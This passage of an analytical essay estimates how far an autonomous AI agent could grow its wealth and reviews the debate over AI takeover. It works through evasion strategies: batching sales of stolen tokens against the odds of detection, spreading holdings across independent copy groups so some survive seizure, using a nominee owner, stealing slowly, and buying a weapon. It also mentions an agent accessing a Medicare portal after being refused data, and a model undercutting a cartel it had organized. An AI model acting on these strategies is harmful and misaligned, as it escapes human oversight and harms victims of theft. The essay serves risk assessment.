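None of this protected the money from theft. On December 29, 2020, 127,272 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, disappeared within two hours from Lubian, a mining business that prosecutors link to Prince. VnExpress reports that over the following years Chen and his company sent the thief 1,500 blockchain messages offering a reward for the coins' return, and got no reply. The coins the United States now holds appear to be the same ones. American officials have not explained how they got them, and a Chinese government cybersecurity center has accused the United States of stealing them.

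Chen therefore never had the $15 billion reported in headlines. More than three quarters of that value came from a rise in the coins' price after he no longer had them. By late November 2026, the coins were worth about $7.9 billion.

Prince's protection lasted for most of a decade, and the group made billions in that time, but governments eventually responded and it did not keep them. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions in October 2025, and Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. According to The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans*, he ended up in the custody of the police ministry he had allegedly paid for protection. Cambodia says it has arrested at least six Prince leaders and frozen nearly $1 billion of property, and in November the United States sanctioned 41 more businesses linked to the group, according to Soha's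 *Mỹ giáng đòn trừng phạt vào cá nhân, công ty*.

The forfeiture case continues, and Chen disputes the allegations. In March 2026 his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss it, calling many of the claims "provably and obviously false", and prosecutors replied that he has no standing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*. In June the government asked the judge to make Chen and Prince answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026). Dozens of other parties also claim the coins.

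### Two lawful companies

Anthropic grew faster than any of the criminals, but it didn't start with small sums. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and raised $124 million that May, nearly two years before the company released a product. That was about 2,400 times what the hypothetical agent earns in a year. In February 2026 investors put in another $30 billion in a single round. The first investors based their decision on the founders' record as researchers, and would have learned very little from a few profitable weeks of freelance coding.

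Investors could fund Anthropic because it was a company, which can issue shares, sign contracts and be sued. Businesses that give it their code and documents also rely on this legal status. An agent could get the same status only through a legal owner.

Tether is better evidence that a very small group can reach the civilization-relevant range. It reported about $13 billion of profit for 2024, when it had between 100 and 200 employees, or at least $65 million per employee. Customers get a token that pays no interest for each dollar they give Tether, which invests the dollars, mostly in US government debt, and keeps the return. The value of the tokens in circulation grew from about $10 million at the start of 2017 to $137 billion at the end of 2024. About $7 billion of the 2024 profit came from interest, and most of the rest was unrealized gains on Tether's gold and bitcoin.

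An AI agent could easily write the software for such a token. Persuading people to leave $137 billion with the agent would be much harder, and Tether came close to losing its customers' trust. In 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo stopped handling Tether's transfers. In 2021 Tether agreed to pay $41 million to an American regulator, which had found that the company held enough ordinary money to back its tokens on only 28% of the days in a 26-month sample. Customers stayed anyway, probably because most exchanges already used the token and switching was inconvenient.

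Tether was also lucky. Its reserves earned almost nothing when interest rates were near zero, but rates rose sharply from 2022, just after the number of its tokens had grown enormously.

### How many others started

These cases show that growth to billions is possible, even for an anonymous programmer or a firm with fewer than 200 employees. They are a poor guide to how likely such growth is, because people remember them for having succeeded.

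The best counts of actors that did not grow this large are for American businesses. In *The Constant* (2013), written for the Kauffman Foundation, Paul Kedrosky estimated that between 125 and 250 of the companies founded each year eventually reach $100 million in annual revenue. Americans start about 550,000 businesses with employees each year, so between 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 4,400 get that far. Of the roughly six million American companies with employees, only a few hundred have annual revenue of $10 billion or more. That is fewer than 1 in 10,000, and many of those companies are several decades old.

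Most of the six million are restaurants, dentists and builders whose owners never planned to grow very large. An agent that tried hard to grow should have better odds than they do. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied founders who were trying to grow, at American companies with venture capital. Almost three quarters of these founders ended up with nothing for their shares, while a few got more than $1 billion.

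Satoshi's imitators have done much worse. The data company CoinGecko counted nearly 7 million cryptocurrencies listed since 2021, and more than half had stopped trading by early 2025. Bitcoin still makes up 58% of the value of all cryptocurrencies, according to CoinLab. Many of the 7 million were jokes or swindles, so a serious project's odds are better than one in millions, but nobody knows by how much. No comparable count exists for scam syndicates, because most of those that failed early left no records.

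Long odds would matter less if early earnings showed which actors would succeed, but an earnings level that half of all businesses reach can at most double a business's estimated chance of success. Suppose one new business in 3,000 eventually reaches $100 million, half of all new businesses net $1,000 a week, and every eventual success is in that half. Learning that a business nets $1,000 a week then raises its chance of reaching $100 million from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,500.

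In most of these cases, early earnings would not have helped a forecaster. Satoshi's coins had no price for most of 2009, Anthropic had investors long before it had customers, and running an internet café does not prepare someone to run a conglomerate. North Korea is the best counterexample, because its hackers were breaking into exchanges in 2017 and have since stolen larger and larger sums. But they had the state's support from the beginning, so their small thefts are not evidence of what they could have done without it.

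Research on ordinary companies also gives little reason to expect fast early growth to continue. In *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (2007), Alex Coad studied French manufacturers and found that small firms that grew unusually fast in one year tended to do worse the next. Growth was more likely to continue at large firms.

Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern made better predictions in *Where Is Silicon Valley?* (2015), using facts about Californian companies from around the time they registered. Companies were much more likely to go public or sell for a high price within a few years if they registered in Delaware, the usual choice for founders who want outside investors, or if they soon obtained a patent or a trademark. Founders make these choices when they plan to raise money and grow, often before they have earned anything.

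## How the limits interact, and whether copying or greater skill lifts them

An agent that gets around one limit often runs into another sooner. A thief who sells stolen tokens in small batches gets a better price for them, but every batch is another chance for somebody to notice.

### Trade-offs between the limits

Suppose an agent has stolen tokens with a nominal value of $1 million. It sells them in a pool that has $1 million on each side and the same pricing rule as the pool for the Lobstar Wilde tokens. Selling them all at once brings in $500,000. If other traders refill the pool between sales, ten equal batches bring in about $909,000, and a hundred smaller ones bring in $990,000.

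Now suppose each batch carries a 2% chance of the agent being caught and losing everything. If it sells in a hundred batches, the chance that all of them go through is only 13%, so it averages about $131,000. It does best with seven batches, averaging $760,000 in total. The table shows what happens when the agent has more tokens to sell in the same pool.

| Nominal value of the tokens | Best number of batches | Average takings | Share of nominal value |
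|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 | $760,000 | 76% |
| $10 million | 18 | $4.5 million | 45% |
| $100 million | 36 | $12.8 million | 13% |

Selling a hundred times as many tokens brings in only 17 times as much, because the agent has to accept both a worse price and a higher risk. The calculation probably overstates the price, since it assumes that the pool refills completely even after dozens of sales. But it also overstates the loss from getting caught, because a thief may already have moved some of the money out of reach by then.

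Secrecy also keeps an agent out of the deepest markets, because the brokers and banks that provide access check identities. If hiding confines the agent to markets with a hundredth of the volume, it needs an edge about 4.6 times as large to earn as much from a trade.

An agent that wants to stay ahead of its rivals has to grow quickly, which attracts attention, but slow growth gives people more months to notice. If the monthly chance of discovery rises in proportion to the speed of growth, the total risk is the same at any speed. Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings, and if each doubling carries a 5% risk however long it takes, the agent has a 60% chance of completing all ten. Slow growth is safer only if growing twice as fast more than doubles the monthly risk. For a single theft, speed clearly helps, because even a stablecoin issuer needs some time to freeze the money.

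A lawful business doesn't have to hide and can use the deepest markets, but it needs an owner who can pass the identity checks, and the money belongs to that owner. An agent might recruit someone to own the business on paper while secretly making the decisions itself, but it would then depend on one person who could expose it or keep the money.

Growth sometimes loosens a limit instead. The Prince Group allegedly used its profits to buy protection from the police, and a large lawful company can afford good lawyers and negotiate better terms with its bank.

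### Many small copies

Copying seems to avoid most of these trade-offs. An AI agent could run many copies of itself, each operating at too small a scale to move prices or interest an investigator, and together they could earn a fortune.

Holden Karnofsky makes a detailed case for taking copying seriously in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagines an AI system that can do anything a remote worker can do, and assumes it takes 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computers that trained the system could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. The copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives a lower figure of millions of copies, based on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027.

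These copies would run on the developer's own computers, but an agent acting alone would have to rent or steal computers. A high-end AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, enough for ten of Karnofsky's copies at best. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, each copy would cost about $34 a week, so a copy that brought in $1,000 a week could pay the rent for about 30 copies. The copies could easily afford to multiply, and would be more likely to run out of customers or get caught than to run out of money for chips.

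Suppose the copies start with $1 million between them and double their holdings every month, but investigators find a fifth of the copies each month and seize what they hold. The total then grows 1.6-fold a month and reaches $1 billion in about 15 months. The agent can therefore treat getting caught as a running cost.

Copying helps the network survive only if investigators find the copies separately. If finding one copy reveals all the others, a 5% monthly chance of discovery gives the network a 46% chance of lasting 15 months. A 20% monthly chance lowers that to less than 4%.

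The average outcome doesn't show this difference. A network that loses exactly a fifth of its holdings every month has about $1.15 billion after 15 months. If the network instead has a 20% chance each month of losing everything, and otherwise loses nothing, it has a 96% chance of ending up with nothing and otherwise ends up with $33 billion. The average is still about $1.15 billion. Those odds are less reassuring about AI risk than they look, because if a hundred people started such networks, three or four might survive.

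An agent could improve its odds by dividing its copies into unconnected groups. If it splits the $1 million among ten groups, and each has a 20% monthly chance of losing everything, there is about a 30% chance that at least one group lasts 15 months. Each surviving group would then have $3.3 billion. With a hundred groups, the chance rises to 97%, although each survivor would have only about $330 million. A hundred groups, rather than a million independent copies, would therefore be enough to make it likely that at least one survives, as long as the groups really were independent.

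### What copies have in common

Real independence may be hard to achieve. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) designed a network that pays for its own growth and tested it in simulation. Each member is a program on a rented server that shares openly licensed videos and holds its own bitcoin. Every twelve hours, it checks whether it needs to extend its lease. If it has enough money left, it rents a server for a copy of itself and gives the copy 40% of its remaining bitcoin.

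With €10,000 and no income, the network grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, then stopped growing, and its last server expired on day 153. In another run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave it an income of ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments never arrived. The network usually had between 40 and 80 servers and was still running after 510 days, even though 190 servers had expired, so it was good at replacing its losses. But the income came from the simulation, not from customers, and nobody was trying to shut the servers down.

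The servers also share several weaknesses. They all rent from one marketplace. Each checks the same code repository every minute and installs any new code without verifying who wrote it, so anyone who broke into the repository could take over the whole network. An expiring server that can't find another live one sends its remaining money to the same emergency wallet as every other server. Parents pay their copies in bitcoin on a public ledger, so an investigator who identified one server might be able to trace its relatives.

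Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge most of these weaknesses and plan to fix some of them. But removing such links has drawbacks. Groups with separate code can't all install an improvement at once, and groups that never send one another money can't rescue one that runs out. Groups running on the same AI model would share its habits, but if each used a different model, most would not have the best one. Small separate operations are also expensive. The simulated network's storage cost about ten times the usual commercial rate because it rented every server at retail prices.

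### Adding a ceiling

The copies' growth so far has had no limit from the size of the market. Let *K* be the total holdings at which their method stops making a profit. Suppose that the monthly return falls steadily from 100% for very small holdings to zero at *K*, and that investigators still take a fifth of the total each month. Holdings of *H* then become

0.8 × *H* × (2 − *H*/*K*)

a month later. Growth stops when *H* reaches three quarters of *K*. At that point, the copies gain 25% a month, and investigators take all of the gain.

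If *K* is $10 billion, the network still reaches $1 billion in about 15 months, and its holdings level off at $7.5 billion. If *K* is $100 million, they level off at $75 million, however many copies the agent runs.

An agent that wanted income instead of growth would do best to stop growing at three eighths of *K*, where it could withdraw about 11% of *K* every month. Withdrawing $10 billion a year would require a method with a *K* of about $7.4 billion. That method would have to return more than 60% a month on nearly $3 billion, close to what the Medallion fund averaged in a year.

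The result therefore depends mainly on what we assume about *K* and about whether investigators who find one copy can find the rest. If *K* is too low, the copies can't reach $1 billion even if nobody ever catches them, so the second assumption matters only when *K* is high enough. Running more copies doesn't raise *K*, and it helps against detection only if the new copies are separate from the old ones.

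### What greater skill changes

Today's agents may get stuck at sums that a more capable agent could easily exceed. The benefit of greater skill depends on which limit the agent faces and on whether everyone else's AI improves too.

| Limit | If only the agent improves | If everyone's AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an existing pool of money | It can take a larger share, but not more than all of it | Defenders may shrink the pool, for example by fixing flaws |
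| Competition | It wins more often | Most of the advantage disappears |
| Detection | It hides better | The result depends on whether hiding or searching improves faster |
| Permission from banks and owners | It talks its way past more checks | Banks may make their checks stricter |

Grace (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). She points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. In a contest for a fixed prize, a better AI system can beat people but can't win more than the prize.

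In trading, skill matters a great deal at first. But an agent's edge is the difference between its prediction and the market price, which reflects what other traders know. If other traders start using the same model, the price will reflect the agent's insight before the agent can trade on it.

It is harder to predict whether copying or greater skill would lift the limit set by detection. A bank can see all of its customers' payments and use the same AI models as the agent, but the agent may need to find only one careless bank.

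An agent can also create a new pool, for example by developing a treatment for a common disease. But to sell the treatment, the agent would need clinical trials, regulators' approval and a company to hold the rights. Greater skill would help with all of these, but the agent would still need the permission of the people involved.

### Breaking a currency's cryptography

Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, jokes that stealing everyone's cryptocurrency would be a great way for an AI system in a science-fiction novel to make money. The idea is a good test of what extreme skill could achieve.

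If an agent discovered how to calculate the secret keys that control bitcoin, it could send other people's coins to itself, and the network would accept the payments as genuine. About 20 million bitcoin exist, worth roughly $1.2 trillion at the late November 2026 price. In principle, the agent could take a large part of that.

But people pay for bitcoin because they believe only the owner of a coin can spend it. If millions of coins moved without their owners' consent, both this belief and the price of bitcoin would collapse. Exchanges would probably stop trading within hours. Users might also agree to adopt new cryptography and cancel the thefts. Most Ethereum users accepted a similar change in 2016 to reverse a theft of about $50 million.

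The agent would do better to steal slowly, so that each theft looked as if the owner had been careless with a key. Another $1 billion or $2 billion a year might not stand out beside North Korea's thefts, though that figure is only a guess. It is far below $10 billion a year, let alone $1.2 trillion. The agent would still have to sell the coins through exchanges that check identities or through dealers willing to launder them. It would also lose its advantage if someone else made the same discovery and published it.

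The agent would do better to bet on a fall in the price and then reveal the discovery. It could make a lot of money, perhaps billions, because the collapse would no longer hurt it. But it could win no more than other traders had staked against it. The exchange holding the bets might fail or refuse to pay, and investigators would look closely at anyone who had made a huge bet just before the collapse.

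So even an agent with near-perfect skill at theft would end up with only a small fraction of what it could technically take. The same would apply to any asset that loses its value when people stop trusting the system behind it. Stolen computing power is an exception because it stays useful after the theft becomes public, as long as the thief still has access to it.

### The wider disagreement about AI and power

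Most people who expect AI to gain resources easily have much more capable systems in mind. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI system that improves itself until it has one or more "superpowers". A reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six, including hacking, which the system could use to steal money and hardware, and economic productivity, which it could use to earn money.

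Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. By definition, a system with a superpower in earning money could outearn everyone else combined. The dispute is over whether any system could get that far, and how others would react on the way. A member of the reading group predicted that people would permanently close the world's stock markets before letting one AI trader dominate them.

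Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The online supplement to Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent systems "a dicey affair". They argue that a system much more intelligent than people could develop technologies and strategies that nobody had prepared for.

Karnofsky thinks superintelligence isn't necessary, because enough AI copies with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and build their own economy. Some people object that rival companies and governments would also have AI, so no single system could dominate. He replies in Cold Takes that this wouldn't help if the AI systems cooperated against people. Competition between agents would then largely stop being a limit. There is little evidence on whether they would cooperate, though in a simulated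 test, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut a cartel it had just organized.

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues (2026) judge, on narrower grounds, that AI agents able to run entire hacking campaigns could sustain themselves without human support.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one system could pull so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky began debating this online in late 2008, and their debate was later collected as a book. In a passage from *Age of Em*, reprinted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson compares the scenario to a comic book plot. He says a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to become better at stealing or innovating than everyone else combined, including all the other AI systems, within days to months.

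Hanson gives 15 reasons for doubt. For example, he argues that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses and that new designs for AI systems had made only a modest difference over 60 years. The list is very brief. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites don't support his claims as strongly as he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. Some of the reasons may also be less convincing now, because AI has improved enormously since 2016. But the leading AI companies have stayed within months of one another, which supports Hanson's point about rivals.

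Grace mainly argues that people owe most of their power to society. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has the knowledge, tools and trading partners that billions of other people have built up. Someone twice as clever as Bob gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. Grace gives a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is a useful advantage but far too small to start a takeover.

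On this view, an AI system would gain power mainly by selling its work, and how much it gained would depend on what people allowed it to do. If its owners kept the proceeds, it might gain nothing. But Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so she doesn't think these considerations rule out a takeover in the long run.

She also argues that the usual case for AI risk would apply to corporations too, because they have goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can, yet they haven't taken over the world. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation consists of relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and have difficulty coordinating.

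Jenner and Treutlein's more important reply is that Grace focuses on systems slightly more capable than a person. People want AI to achieve very difficult things, so they will keep building more capable systems, and eventually some of these will be able to overpower humanity. This is a good reason not to assume that the limits on today's agents will last. But banks, police and competitors will have better AI by then too, so the limits would lift only if agents improved faster than everyone who might stop them, or if those others gave up control voluntarily.

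The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize human decisions even more. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a technology that people can shape and control. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In an interview summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor says that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to gain power in the real world. The Medicare incident is a partial counterexample, because the agent got into the portal after being refused some of the data, though OpenAI had given it internet access.

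Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect agents to become much more capable, and Karnofsky expects them to become much more numerous. None of these writers relies much on what an agent earns from a vending business or a price gap, so whether an agent can make $1,000 a week today is weak evidence for or against their views. Their critics' arguments apply most clearly to an agent of roughly human ability that is surrounded by other people's AI systems and depends on services that can refuse it.

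### Whether a small sum would be enough

An agent might be dangerous even with limited wealth. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AI systems, safe from shutdown. These systems could then recruit human allies, make money, develop weapons and break into computers around the world.

At the rent calculated earlier, $34 a week each, a million copies would cost about $1.75 billion a year, a large sum for an agent starting from nothing. A thousand copies would cost about $1.75 million a year, still about 34 times the hypothetical agent's income. More efficient models or stolen computers would reduce both costs.

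Suppose something decisive, such as the equipment for a very dangerous weapon, cost $5 million. About a hundred agents each netting $1,000 a week could pay for it in a year. They wouldn't need a deep market, and they might well finish before any government took an interest in their income. Evidence that an agent could reliably earn small sums would then be much more alarming, because agents would no longer need to progress to earning very large sums.

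But the agent would still have to find such a thing, get someone to sell it, and use it successfully. Sellers of dangerous equipment may be few and closely watched, so even a buyer with plenty of money could be blocked. Expertise may also be scarcer than money. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

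An agent also seems unlikely to gain a decisive advantage over the whole world with only $5 million, because governments spend far more than that on weapons every day. The risk is more plausible if AI makes something possible that no government has tried, or if the agent wants to cause destruction instead of gaining control. In either case, what an agent could do with a few million dollars matters much more than the size of the largest fortune it could build.
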